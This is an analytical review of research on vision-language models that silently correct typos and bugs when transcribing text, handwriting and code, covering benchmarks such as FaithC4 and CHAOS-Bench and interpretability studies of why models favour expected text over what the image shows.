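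Handwriting also makes indentation harder to copy, because people do not indent by exact amounts. Islam and colleagues handle this with geometry. The OCR service returns a box around each line of text, and their program measures how far each line starts to the right of the line above, as a share $\delta$ of the image width. In their sample, lines that were not indented further started 0.7% to the right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8%. Indented lines started 7.8% to the right, with a standard deviation of 2.5%. Treating both groups as normal distributions that are equally likely in advance gives

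$$P(\text{indent} \mid \delta) = \frac{f_{\text{indent}}(\delta)}{f_{\text{indent}}(\delta) + f_{\text{no indent}}(\delta)}$$

where each $f$ is the density of that group's distribution. The probability passes one half at a shift of about 2.7%, or 27 pixels in a photograph 1,000 pixels wide. When a line starts further left than the one above, the program looks back up the page for the earlier line whose left edge matches best and gives the new line the same depth.

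A language model receives the text only after the position of the ink has determined the indentation, and its task is to correct recognition errors. This order helps faithful copying because the model's expectations about loops can't affect the initial indentation. But the model can still change the indentation afterwards, and Islam and colleagues name this among the unwanted changes they were trying to prevent, along with the loss of a student's comment.

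With a simple prompt, the language model removed many recognition errors but also tended to fix errors in the code's logic. Islam and colleagues found that a strict rule against fixing any logical or numerical error was particularly important. Their best combination reduced the error rate from 30% to 5% with few logical fixes. Even with the rule, the model changed the student's `number / 2` to `number % 2`.

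More recent papers on student handwriting raise similar concerns, but the closest examples involve mathematics and engineering instead of code. *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (2026), which covers university students' handwritten solutions, instructs two Qwen3-VL models not to solve the problem or correct the student's mathematics. The prompt includes the example that if the student wrote F = m, the model must not return F = ma. That change would be the same kind of repair as restoring `range(k)`, because the model has learned the standard formula and the student's version looks like an unfinished copy of it. *OmniHandwritingOCR* (2026), a benchmark with about 77,570 labelled images that include real student work, is designed to find where a model's output drifts from what is on the page into "plausible correction". The prompt and the benchmark's aim are evidence that researchers expect such repairs, but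 not of how often they happen.

It is also unclear how well a warning works on code. For prose, Lee and colleagues tested two small Qwen models with and without an explicit ban on corrections in the prompt. The ban reduced the extra errors on altered words by roughly 30–50%. Shi and colleagues asked for an exact copy but did not mention mistakes in the code, so a stricter prompt might have produced somewhat different results.

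### Screenshots, videos and planted bugs

The images in the experiment by Shi and colleagues are tidier than most real screenshots. A screenshot may include line numbers, a cursor, a red underline beneath an error or a pop-up menu that covers part of a line. A model may guess the covered text or copy line numbers into the code, and the experiment does not measure either problem.

Code in videos is harder to transcribe because the presenter is often still typing. A frame might end at `for i in range(k -`. A faithful transcription would stop there, but a model that has seen many finished loops may complete the line, just as it might turn F = m into F = ma. The user then gets code that was not in the frame and that the presenter may never have typed.

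A video also shows the same code in many frames, and older extraction tools such as ACE merge their readings from several of them. This should help with misreadings, because compression and movement blur different characters in different frames, but it will probably help less with rewriting. If a model repairs a line to read `range(k)` in one frame, it will tend to make the same repair in the others, and a majority vote would then keep it.

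A controlled test would plant known bugs in images of printed code and count how often a model repairs them. A short literature search in December 2026 found no such test of current models, though one may exist. The 11 programs that Islam and colleagues used are the nearest equivalent, but the only VLM they tested on them was GPT-4V, which is now outdated.

Such a test would need to distinguish repairs from misreadings. One way is to show the same characters where they are right and where they are wrong. For example, the function `count_below(xs, limit)` should use `x < limit`, and `count_up_to(xs, limit)` should use `x <= limit`. Drawing each function once with each operator gives four images, two of which contain a bug. A model that overlooks the `=` because it is small should do so about equally often in both functions. If it drops the `=` mainly from `count_below`, where dropping it fixes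 the bug, the likely cause is the model's expectation of what the code should be.

The test would also have to be much larger than 11 programs. If a model repaired 1% of planted bugs, an evaluator would need to plant about 300 bugs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one repair. With 11 programs, the chance is about 10%.

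## Prose that contains mistakes

Several groups have tested models on prose with planted typos, though a similar test for printed code with planted bugs may not exist yet. The most detailed of the prose tests is FaithC4, which Lee and colleagues built at Amazon. They took passages of web text that fit on one page, altered some of the words and rendered each page in sharp 9-point type. The benchmark has 500 pages in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean.

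Each English page comes in four versions: the original, one with scrambled words ("sdanartd" for "standard"), one with letters swapped for similar-looking ones ("stsndord"), and one with whole words replaced by random letters ("xkpmewqi"). Lee and colleagues altered only words of at least four letters with no digits or punctuation, and they altered enough of them to change about 5% of the characters on a page. In English, this meant altering 7.3% of the words for scrambling, 7.7% for look-alikes and 4.1% for random letters.

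Lee and colleagues tested 15 systems: eight general-purpose VLMs, five VLMs specialised in OCR, and the traditional programs Tesseract and docTR. They gave the general models the instruction "Extract all text from this document image". It did not mention mistakes or exact copying, so a model that corrected a typo did not clearly disobey. Lee and colleagues dropped pages on which a system refused, got stuck in a loop or otherwise failed. This left 456 of the 500 English pages for Gemini 3 Flash, though they list no such failures for it in English and do not explain the gap.

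### Error rates on altered pages

The table gives the word error rate on the original English pages for nine of the systems, and how many percentage points each kind of alteration added to it.

| System | Type | Original | Scrambled | Look-alike | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | general VLM | 0.34% | +0.13 | +0.23 | −0.01 |
| docTR | traditional | 0.55% | +0.12 | +0.45 | +0.11 |
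| Tesseract | traditional | 0.31% | +0.17 | +0.72 | +0.20 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | OCR VLM | 0.16% | +0.61 | +0.84 | +0.10 |
| LightOnOCR-2 | OCR VLM | 0.14% | +1.40 | +1.10 | +0.21 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | general VLM | 0.40% | +1.94 | +1.98 | +0.59 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | general VLM | 0.22% | +2.29 | +1.95 | +0.81 |
| olmOCR-2 | OCR VLM | 0.25% | +3.42 | +2.48 | +0.76 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | general VLM | 1.38% | +6.90 | +6.77 | +3.21 |

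Traditional OCR lost less than 0.8 points in every condition. The OCR-specialised VLMs lost between 0.1 and 3.4 points, and the general VLMs lost up to 6.9. A system that got every scrambled word wrong and read everything else as before would lose about 7.3 points, and InternVL came close to that loss.

Lee and colleagues explain this order by the strength of each system's language prior. Gemini 3 Flash does not fit that explanation well. As a commercial general-purpose model, it presumably has a prior at least as strong as that of a model with 4 billion parameters, yet it lost no more than Tesseract. Perhaps it reads the image better, so its prior has less effect on the output.

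They also write that the order holds in all three languages, but their tables don't really support this. In Chinese, the general model Qwen3-VL-4B did not get worse, while Tesseract lost 0.3 to 0.7 points. In Korean, random letters hurt Tesseract more than any other system, and it already got 40% of the words wrong on the original pages. Gemini 3 Flash lost up to 2.1 points in Korean, so its stability in English does not fully carry over.

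The contrast between VLMs and traditional OCR does have independent support. *Reading or Guessing?* reports a similar experiment on Ancient Greek and Arabic text. Heavy changes to the characters raised the median character error rate by 11 to 42 points for five VLMs and by 3 to 6 points for two traditional programs. Shuffling intact words added less than 2 points for any system. The VLMs had much more trouble with unfamiliar words than with nonsensical sentences. They could have been repairing the words, but they could also just be worse at reading unfamiliar letter sequences.

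Scores on clean text would have predicted little of the loss from scrambling. LightOnOCR-2 had the lowest error rate on the original pages but lost eight times as many points to scrambling as Tesseract. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-4B were level on clean pages but also differed in how much they lost. Across all 15 systems, the rank correlation between the clean error rate and the points lost to scrambling is about 0.26 (1 would mean identical rankings), which is hard to distinguish from zero with so few systems.

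Larger models don't reliably do better either. Lee and colleagues compared Qwen3.5 models from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The error rate on clean text fell from 0.39% to 0.17%, but the largest model still lost 1.4 points when the text was scrambled, compared with 1.8 for the smallest and 1.0 for the 2-billion version. These figures are rough, since the 4-billion version lost 1.5 points in this comparison but 2.3 in the main test. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

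In an earlier study with the same title, Lee and colleagues altered words in scientific papers and software documentation. The models they tested included a much larger one, Qwen3-VL-235B. On the scientific papers, look-alike letters lowered its word-level F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 12 points, compared with 14 points for the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B.

### How many words did the models rewrite?

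In the FaithC4 paper, Lee and colleagues write that Qwen3.5-4B "rewrites 27.4% of perturbed words". This is a share of the model's errors. It cannot be a share of all scrambled words, because the model got only 3.00% of them wrong. The share of all scrambled words that it rewrote is therefore

$$0.0300 \times 0.2735 \approx 0.0082$$

or about one in 120. The earlier study supports this reading, because there Lee and colleagues state that their categories cover only words that a model failed to copy literally.

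The same multiplication for other systems gives:

| System | Scrambled words wrong | Share of those errors that are rewritings | Scrambled words rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.4% | 46% | 4.8% |
| olmOCR-2 | 4.8% | 59% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4.0% | 31% | 1.2% |
| LightOnOCR-2 | 2.0% | 54% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.0% | 27% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3.4% | 24% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
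| Tesseract | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |

LightOnOCR-2 rewrote only slightly more scrambled words than Qwen3.5-4B did. The published breakdown makes it look like one of the worst models because more than half of its errors were rewritings, but it made few errors on scrambled words overall.

These rates are only as good as the 3.00% and its counterparts, and there is a reason to think that those are too low.

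### Errors in the untouched words

Lee and colleagues report that altered words also lead to more errors in the unaltered words around them. On pages with scrambled words, Qwen3-VL-4B got 2.93% of the unaltered words wrong, 7.3 times its rate on the original pages. Qwen3.5-4B's error rate was 6.3 times as high as on the original pages. For Tesseract and docTR, the increase was between 1.2 and 2.7 times across all three kinds of alteration.

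An average English page has 599 words, about 44 of them scrambled. At the published rates, Qwen3.5-4B would get one or two of the scrambled words and about 12 of the others wrong, compared with two errors on an unaltered page. Someone who proofread only the scrambled words would miss nine errors in ten.

That result would be important if the split between altered and untouched words is right, but another experiment in the same paper casts doubt on that split. To study what happens inside Qwen3-VL-4B, Lee and colleagues highlighted one word on each page and asked the model to read it. The model failed to copy 31% of the scrambled words exactly, though it supposedly got only 4% of scrambled words wrong on full pages. Reading a single highlighted word is a different task, but it isn't very hard, since the model got 96% of unaltered words right.

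Suppose instead that the untouched words kept their clean error rate of 0.40%, and that all the additional errors fell on altered words. For scrambling, the error rate on altered words would then be

$$\frac{0.073 \times 3.95 + 0.927 \times 2.93 - 0.927 \times 0.40}{0.073} \approx 36\%$$

The first two terms in the numerator are the errors on the whole page, in percent of all words, and the third is what the untouched words would contribute anyway. The same calculation for the other alterations gives figures that are also close to the results for highlighted words:

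| Qwen3-VL-4B, altered words wrong | Scrambled | Look-alike | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pages, as published | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| Full pages, if untouched words were unaffected | 36% | 34% | 25% |
| Single highlighted word | 31% | 37% | 24% |

The agreement may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if the scoring program had assigned many errors to the wrong words, for example because word positions no longer matched after it cleaned up the text. The totals for whole pages can also be explained without errors spreading to unaltered words, because in English no system's word error rate rose by more than the share of words altered.

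If the errors did land on the wrong words, the factor of 7.3 is far too high and the rewriting rates above are too low. With highlighted words, Qwen3-VL-4B restored the original in 4.9% of the scrambled cases, about four times the 1.2% calculated from the full pages. So the true rate for Qwen3.5-4B could be several percent, even though 0.8% is the correct reading of the published tables. The page-level error rates would not change, because they do not depend on the split.

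Altered characters probably cause some errors elsewhere in the text. On Chinese pages with random substitutions, Gemma4-E4B's character error rate rose by 6.1 points although only 5.1% of the characters had been changed, so some of the added errors must be in unchanged characters. But this model misread 13% of the characters on the original pages, so it is not a good guide to stronger models.

FaithC4 cannot show how a single typo affects the transcription of nearby words. Its altered English pages have about 25 to 46 altered words each, and Lee and colleagues do not report how errors vary with distance from an altered word. A document with a few natural typos is a better test of a single typo's effect.

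### Real typos in a long report

The DAISY Consortium used such a document, the 317-page final report of Canada's Mass Casualty Commission. Each comparison covered about 70,000 words. The two million words in the title *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* are probably the total across repeated conversions, since 28 runs of the AI-based tools at 70,000 words each come to 1.96 million.

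The consortium matched paragraphs of at least 100 characters between each tool's output and the text stored in the PDF, listed every word that differed, and checked the differences against the printed page. After it discarded the faults in the stored text, few changes remained:

| Tool | Runs | Changes to the printed text |
|---|---|---|
| ABBYY FineReader 14 (traditional OCR) | 2 | no rewording; seven accent errors, one after French was switched on |
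| Gemini 3.5 Flash, first prompt | 1 | four: "theme" to "them", "came" to "come", one Mi'kmaq name, and the surname Mae to Mac |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, told to copy verbatim | 5 | none to two per run |
| Marker | 7 | the same seven in every run, including "denturist" to "dentist", plus some misread letters |
| Mistral OCR | 5 | the place name Portapique to "Portuguese", three to five times in every run |
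| Equalify Reflow | 5 | "theme" to "them" and about 260 quotation marks in every run; paraphrases such as "reading" to "hearing" in most |
| PaddleOCR-VL 1.5 | 5 | eight to twelve per run, including lost digits and "disserved" to "dissolved" |

Most of the 70,000 words had no mistakes to correct, which helps explain why there were only four changes. The tools' corrections reveal at least four real typos in the report: "theme" for "them", "came" for "come", "that" for "than" and "provided" for "provide". Gemini corrected two of them in its first run, Marker, a conversion tool built on neural networks, corrected all four in every run, and FineReader corrected none. A tool can therefore correct half the typos or more and still change very few words overall, so someone who needs the typos preserved should look at the share of typos corrected rather than the rate per word.

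The DAISY test confirms, on a real document, that VLM-based tools repair mistakes that traditional OCR copies. Gemini also copied tens of thousands of surrounding words almost perfectly, so a large spread of errors seems unlikely for strong models on ordinary documents.

FaithC4 also has few errors like the typos in the report. "Theme" is a correctly spelled word, and only the sentence ("enable theme to provide") shows that it is wrong, whereas scrambling mostly produces strings that are not words. This could be why Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected "theme" while its predecessor, Gemini 3 Flash, restored none of the scrambled words in FaithC4, although the two models may also differ. Many bugs in code, such as `range(k - 1)`, are more like "theme" than the scrambled "sdanartd", because the faulty expression is valid by itself.

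Gemini transcribed more faithfully when told to copy the text verbatim, but the remaining changes varied from run to run. One run had none, while others turned "provided" into "provide" or altered the spelling of a Mi'kmaq name. The consortium concludes that no names changed under this stricter prompt, but two Mi'kmaq names did.

Its method would also have missed some errors, because it left out tables and short paragraphs and could not have matched a paragraph that a tool skipped entirely. A single report, even a long one, has too few typos to give a stable rate.

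### One wrong letter

Models do much worse on CHAOS-Bench, a test that *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026) introduced alongside a small OCR model of the same name. The test changes one letter in each of two or three words on a page from an academic paper, so that each becomes a non-word, and measures how many of them the model transcribes as printed. HunyuanOCR-1.5 reproduced 14% of them, and five other OCR-specialised VLMs reproduced between 3% and 6%. A later model, described in *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026), scored 3.7 points higher than HunyuanOCR-1.5, or about 18%.

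MinerU2.5-Pro kept 6% of the altered words in CHAOS-Bench but, by the published figures, almost 99% of the scrambled words in FaithC4. The gap is large even if FaithC4 assigned errors to the wrong words. One likely reason is that scrambling changed about four letters per word, while a word with one wrong letter closely resembles the original and has an obvious correction. Layout may also contribute, since academic pages are denser than a plain page of web text.

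Illegible print does not explain most of the original failures of Qwen3.5-2B, a small model. In *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained it to preserve altered words, and its score rose from 4% to 60%, so at least 60% of the words must have been readable. *HunyuanOCR-1.5* reports no result for a traditional OCR program, which could have provided another check on legibility. The scores do not show how many of the missing words the models had corrected, because a misread or skipped word counts the same as a corrected one.

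### Newer and larger models

Most of the models in FaithC4 are small, and the stronger ones in more recent tests still rewrite. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *When VLMs Trust Context*, generated 781 pictures of scenes in which a sign or label has a typo, such as "dolphiin" beside a dolphin. They asked 15 models to return the text inside a red box. Every model corrected some of the typos. The following figures are shares of all typos, not of errors:

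| Model | Full scene | Everything outside the box greyed out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.0% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.0% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.2% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.5% | not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.6% | 11.0% |

Gemini 3 Flash restored none of the scrambled words in FaithC4 but corrected one typo in nine here, so its faithfulness depended on the kind of mistake. Cheng and colleagues chose scenes to suggest the correct word, so the first column is a poor estimate for documents. The greyed-out pictures are closer to plain print, but they lack the surrounding sentences that, on a page, would suggest a correction.

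*WildHandBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including still larger ones such as Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3, on 500 handwritten documents. A separate language model judged whether each wrong passage was more predictable than the correct one. It was in 63% to 91% of the models' errors, weighted by length, and in 49% of the errors made by people. These figures are again shares of errors. The measure also counts all inserted text as driven by the language prior, and with messy handwriting a plausible guess may be the best anyone can do. *OmniHandwritingOCR* gives examples of models correcting students' mistakes, which is closer to silent repair, but doesn't report how often this happens.

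None of these experiments planted mistakes in code, and Lee and colleagues list code among the areas where models may behave differently. FaithC4 altered only words made entirely of letters, which excludes names such as `xs2` or `window_sum`. Models can miscopy such names even when the image contains no typo. In their *Render Before Reading* test, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini had copied the variable name `eclf2` as `ec1f2`, replacing the letter l with the digit 1. Neither version is an English word, so a spelling checker would not help choose between them.

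## Why a model writes what it expects instead of what it sees

A model that copies `range(k - 1)` as `range(k)` has either missed the minus sign in the image or detected it and written the more common loop anyway. The copy is the same in both cases, so researchers have tried to distinguish the two causes by examining the models' internals and by testing the models on meaningless text.

### A toy calculation

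The numbers in this example are invented and only illustrate how a model can replace a legible character with one it expects. A real network does not hold two such numbers and multiply them.

Suppose a model has to choose between `k - 1` and `k`. The image favours `k - 1` by 20 to 1, meaning that these pixels are 20 times as likely if the page says `k - 1` as if it says `k`. The prior favours `k` by 50 to 1, because most loops of this kind run `k` times. By Bayes' rule the odds multiply:

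$$\frac{P(\texttt{k})}{P(\texttt{k - 1})} = \frac{50}{1} \times \frac{1}{20} = 2.5$$

The repaired loop is 2.5 times as likely as the faithful copy. A model that always picks the most likely text will repair the loop every time, and one that samples in proportion to the odds will repair it five times in seven. If a sharper screenshot raises the image's odds in favor of the faithful copy to 200 to 1, that copy becomes 200/50, or 4, times as likely as the repair.

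An image that favours the right reading by 20 to 1 is clear enough that a model with a neutral prior would read it correctly 95% of the time. The prior also corrects errors. If the page says `k` and a smudge makes the image favour `k - 1` by 5 to 1, the same prior makes the model favour `k` by 10 to 1. Most text is ordinary, so a model trained to get as many tokens right as possible should learn to rely on its prior. The calculation doesn't show whether larger models rewrite more, because a larger model may both read the image better and have a stronger prior.

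### Predictions with and without the image

In the toy example, the model would give `k` a probability of 98% without the image and 71% with it, so the image makes the rewriting less likely. With a misreading, the image should make the error more likely, since it suggests the wrong character.

*Reading or Guessing?* includes a test of this kind on three models transcribing Ancient Greek. It compares how probable the models' output tokens were with the image and without it. The difference, called the image gain, is roughly how much the image raised the probability of what the model wrote. In olmOCR-2-7B, wrong whole words had a lower image gain than confusions of similar letters, as the toy calculation would suggest. In Qwen3-VL-8B, wrong whole words had a higher image gain, and in Qwen3-VL-2B there was no clear difference. On Arabic text, the median image gain was lower for wrong whole words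 in all three models.

But a high image gain does not rule out the prior as the cause of an error. Without the image, a model assigns "standard" a very low probability at any particular point in a text. When the page shows the scrambled "sdanartd", "standard" may become the most likely output because it is the only real word that looks similar. The image has then raised its probability enormously, but the prior is still the reason the model writes "standard" instead of "sdanartd". The toy calculation omits this effect because it has only two candidates from the start.

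### Inside Qwen3-VL-4B

Lee and colleagues looked for the cause inside Qwen3-VL-4B, using the highlighted-word test from their FaithC4 study. They picked a random word on each of 500 English pages and showed the model each page with that word unaltered and with each of the three alterations. They took two measurements just before the model named the word.

The first is how similar the model's internal state is to its state when the word is unaltered. The language half of the model has 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35, which transform each token's vector in turn. Lee and colleagues took the output of each layer's feed-forward network (one of its two main parts) at the last token of the prompt, and compared the vectors $u$ and $v$ from the altered and unaltered pages:

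$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. The second measurement is attention, the weight a layer gives to other tokens when it draws information from them. Here, those are the visual tokens that cover the highlighted word. Attention in the table is relative to the unaltered page, so 2 means twice as much.

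| | Scrambled | Look-alike | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, layer 12 | 0.9998 | 0.9997 | 0.9994 |
| Similarity, layer 35 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Attention, layer 4 | 2.14 | 1.69 | 1.28 |
| Attention, layer 12 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Attention, layer 32 | 1.93 | 1.68 | 1.13 |
| Original word restored | 4.9% | 6.0% | 0% |

The model never turned a random string back into the original word. This is consistent with the model relying on a prior, since nothing in "xkpmewqi" suggests "standard". It still miscopied almost a quarter of the random strings, mostly by a letter or two. Even among scrambled words, near misses (20.5%) were about four times as common as restorations.

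Attention to the altered word rose in the early and late layers but fell in the middle ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model detects the alteration and rewrites the word anyway. However, they averaged attention over all the words, most of which the model copied correctly, so attention may not have risen for the few it rewrote.

The paper's main evidence comes from sorting the scrambled words into quarters by their similarity at the last layer:

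| Quarter | Mean similarity | Attention weight | Words rewritten | Share of the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least similar | 0.34 | 0.00012 | 0 | 0% |
| Second | 0.45 | 0.00012 | 0 | 0% |
| Third | 0.55 | 0.00011 | 1 | about 1% |
| Most similar | 0.73 | 0.00009 | 19 | about 19% |

The last column corrects the published rates. Lee and colleagues write that the model rewrote 4.66% of the words in the top quarter, but that figure is 19 divided by all the scrambled words in the analysis. The paper's breakdown by word length adds up to 409 words, so a quarter has about 102, and 19 of 102 is about 19%. The contrast between the quarters is therefore stronger than the paper makes it sound. (The breakdown does not explain what happened to the other 91 pages. Perhaps their words were too short to scramble.)

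Lee and colleagues take this to mean that similarity "gates" rewriting, so that the model rewrites a word when the alteration has hardly changed its internal state. But high similarity may be a sign that the model has settled on the original word, rather than the reason it does so. By the last layer, the vector at this position largely determines the first token of the answer, so the model's state when it is about to write "standard" for "sdanartd" should resemble its state when it is about to write "standard" for "standard". The same sorting at an earlier layer would be more informative, but the paper reports only the last one.

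The result for word length has a similar problem. The model rewrote 8% to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters, 3% of those with seven, and none with eight or more. Lee and colleagues call this a sharp cutoff between seven and eight letters. The model clearly rewrote short words more often, but the evidence for a cutoff is only two rewritten words out of 63 with seven letters and none out of 86 with eight or nine. If the rate were the same in both groups, both rewritten words would have seven letters about 18% of the time. Scrambling also moves more letters in a long word, so the number of changed letters may matter more than the length. Other tools do rewrite longer words when the change is small, as Marker did with "denturist".

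The model sometimes answered with a different word from the page, such as "innovation" for "Leonardo" in an article about innovation. Lee and colleagues suggest that this happens by the same mechanism as rewriting, when the alteration has made the word unrecognisable. But the model gave an unrelated word for 2.8% of the unaltered words, compared with about 4% of the altered ones, so most of these errors probably have little to do with the spelling. The model may have misidentified which word was highlighted.

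All of these results are correlations in one model with 4 billion parameters, and the analysis of scrambled words is based on 20 rewritings. Lee and colleagues changed the words on the page but not the model's internal state, so something else, such as how closely the altered word resembles the original, could cause both the similarity and the rewriting. Establishing a cause would require changing the internal state directly and checking whether the model stops rewriting.

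### Attention and the "MMOTEL" sign

Shu, Lin and colleagues, in *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025), come closer to such a test using text in photographs. They edited a sign from "MOTEL" to "MMOTEL" and another from "PULL" to "PULLa", and models still gave the original words. They attribute this to some layers not attending enough to the text.

For each wrong answer, they found the first token that differed from the correct one. They then applied the model's output step to every layer, as if the model had stopped there, to see which token the layer favoured:

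$$S^{\ell} = \frac{P^{\ell}_{\text{wrong}}}{P^{\ell}_{\text{wrong}} + P^{\ell}_{\text{right}}}$$

A score $S^{\ell}$ near 1 means that layer $\ell$ favours the wrong token. Layers tended to favour the correct token when more of the attention among visual tokens went to the area containing the text. The rank correlations between this share of attention and $S^{\ell}$ lay between −0.68 and −0.80 for Qwen2.5-VL and Mini-Monkey on three sets of images.

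The proposed remedy uses this pattern without any retraining. A step called ZoomText first estimates where the text is, by taking the 128 visual tokens that receive the most attention from the question and filtering out those whose attention changes little from the first layer to the last. A second step, Grounded Layer Correction, picks the layer $\ell^*$ that attends most to that area and mixes a little of its output $H^{(\ell^*)}$ into that of the final layer $H^{(L)}$:

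$$\hat{H} = 0.9\, H^{(L)} + 0.1\, H^{(\ell^*)}$$

The remedy raised the score of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL from 48.3 to 53.8 on a new benchmark of 1,740 examples, chosen to include isolated numbers, incomplete words and other text without an obvious meaning. Mini-Monkey gained 4.1 points, and LLaVA-NeXT, which reads text less accurately, gained only 0.6. People scored 96.8, so most of the problem remained.

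This intervention does not support the explanation very well. When Shu and colleagues mixed in a randomly chosen layer, Qwen2.5-VL still scored 53.1, according to the appendix of *When Semantics Mislead Vision*. About 4.8 of the 5.5 points gained therefore came from mixing in some other layer, and only 0.7 from choosing the layer with the most attention on the text. Perhaps many layers still favour the letters on the sign and the last ones shift towards the familiar word, but the experiment does not establish that.

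Lee and colleagues write that rewriting "must depend on something other than attention", which seems to contradict this attention explanation. In their data, however, attention was about a quarter lower in the group of words that contained nearly all the rewritings, as expected if low attention contributed to them. The difference is small, and the two papers measure attention differently, so neither settles whether attention explains the rewriting.

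### Swapping what the model has seen

Activation patching is a more direct method. Researchers run a model on two images, copy part of its internal state from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana that a model calls yellow.

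Nooralahzadeh and colleagues measured how differently each of ten models represented the blue banana and a yellow one. In eight of them, this difference varied by no more than 9% between correct and incorrect answers. These models had apparently encoded the colour even when they gave the expected answer instead. They conclude that the failure comes later, when the image competes with the model's prior expectation.

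They then copied the entire internal state at one intermediate layer from the run with the yellow banana into the run with the blue one. This changed 60% to 84% of the answers from the colour in the picture to the expected colour. Replacing only the last token's state changed at most 1%. At that layer, the information was still spread over the visual tokens. This is a reason for caution about Lee and colleagues' measurements, which all come from the last token.

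The patching is causal evidence that these vectors encode the colour. It's weaker evidence about why the model follows its prior instead of the image, because copying in the whole state amounts to showing the model a yellow banana from that layer onwards. Adjusting the internal state to favour the image improved accuracy by at most 3.8%, and some settings made it worse.

Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Recognition*, applied similar methods to text. They studied attention heads, the parallel units in a layer that each attend to their own selection of tokens. They ranked all 336 heads in Qwen2-VL-2B by how reliably they attended to the part of the image the model was copying. Depending on the material, 13 to 17 of the top 20 were also among the top 20 for copying from ordinary text. Disabling those 20 text-copying heads raised the normalised edit distance of transcriptions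 from 0.11 to 0.62. Reading a page therefore seems to rely largely on the same heads as copying text from a prompt.

They also made 184 pairs of text images that differed in a single character. In each pair, they kept the heads' attention fixed and replaced only what the heads drew from that character with what they drew from it in the other image. This shifted the model's preference towards the other character by 4.5 in raw output score, which multiplies the odds by about 88. The same swap in randomly chosen heads multiplied them by about 2. The factor of 88 is a measured counterpart to the image's 20 to 1 in the toy calculation.

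However, Huangfu and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model had read both images correctly, so the experiment explains successful reading but not rewriting. Repeating it on words that a model rewrites could show whether these heads pass on the altered letters and the prior outweighs them, or whether the heads don't pass them on at all.

### Text without meaning

The toy calculation also predicts that a poorer image makes a model depend more on its prior. DeepSeek-OCR is a good test of this because it was built to read pages from very few visual tokens. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-OCR* (2025), says it can recover more than ten text tokens for each visual token. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this performance comes from the image and how much from predictable text.

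They started with 112 English pages of 600 to 2,500 text tokens each, and removed the meaning in stages. In one version they replaced important words with absurd ones, so that "published" became "breadboxed" and "Speaker" became "Squeaker". In others they swapped two letters or shuffled all the letters in 5% or 10% of the words. Finally they replaced the whole text with random strings of two to ten letters in mixed upper and lower case. They ran the model in three modes, of which Tiny uses the fewest visual tokens and Base the most. The table gives the average precision for four of the versions:

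| Mode | Normal text | Absurd words | Letters shuffled in 10% of words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 88.0% | 76.8% | 76.7% | 19.8% |
| Small | 95.2% | 91.6% | 86.6% | 42.1% |
| Base | 97.9% | 97.3% | 94.0% | 61.7% |

The fall "from approximately 90% to 20%" in the paper's abstract applies only to Tiny. Base lost little on absurd words but 36 points on random strings. In every column, the modes with fewer visual tokens lost more. Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern in code, where the weaker models made block errors mainly at high compression.

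Some of the errors look like rewriting. "Squeaker" came out as "Square", and "eepetadr", a shuffled form of "repeated", came out as "expected". Lee and colleagues' scheme would not count the second example, because "expected" is not the original word.

Liang and colleagues compare DeepSeek-OCR with 11 other systems, although their abstract mentions 13 baseline models, a count that seems to include two modes of DeepSeek-OCR itself. On random strings, Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell from 98.7% to 56.8% and HunyuanOCR from 97.8% to 38.0%. PaddleOCR-v5, which separates finding the text from recognising it, fell only from 94.4% to 89.5%. The larger MonkeyOCR model still scored 80.0%, so Liang and colleagues overstate their result when they write that all the end-to-end models, which go straight from image to text, depend severely on the prior. MinerU's result is little evidence either way because it failed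 even on normal text, where it treated the whole page as a single block.

The results show that DeepSeek-OCR needs predictable text to read well at high compression, but they do not establish the paper's claim that "most" of the model's accuracy is "linguistic hallucination". A model that reads half the letters of a word and correctly infers the rest has used the image. Random strings in mixed case are also harder to read for reasons unrelated to the model overriding the image. For example, a capital O and a small o differ only in size, and the rest of a normal word usually makes clear which one it is.

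PaddleOCR-v5's result shows that the strings were legible in the original image, but they may not have been legible after DeepSeek-OCR compressed the page into a few visual tokens. The drop in Tiny mode therefore probably comes partly from the model filling in letters it could no longer make out and partly from it replacing letters it could still read, and only the latter is silent alteration.

### Which parts of a program invite rewriting?

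Neither Lee and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues tested code, so we can only infer what their results imply for it. Liang and colleagues expect language priors to be less predictive in code, which seems right for only some parts of a program.

On the logic of the toy calculation, rewriting needs two things. The prior must strongly favour one particular alternative, and that alternative must look enough like the written text for the image not to rule it out. The examples below are invented:

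| In the image | What the prior probably favours | More likely error |
|---|---|---|
| `range(k - 1)` in a function that should add up `k` numbers | `range(k)` | rewriting |
| `requests.get(url, timout=10)` | `timeout=10` | rewriting |
| `SECONDS_PER_DAY = 84600` | `86400` | rewriting |
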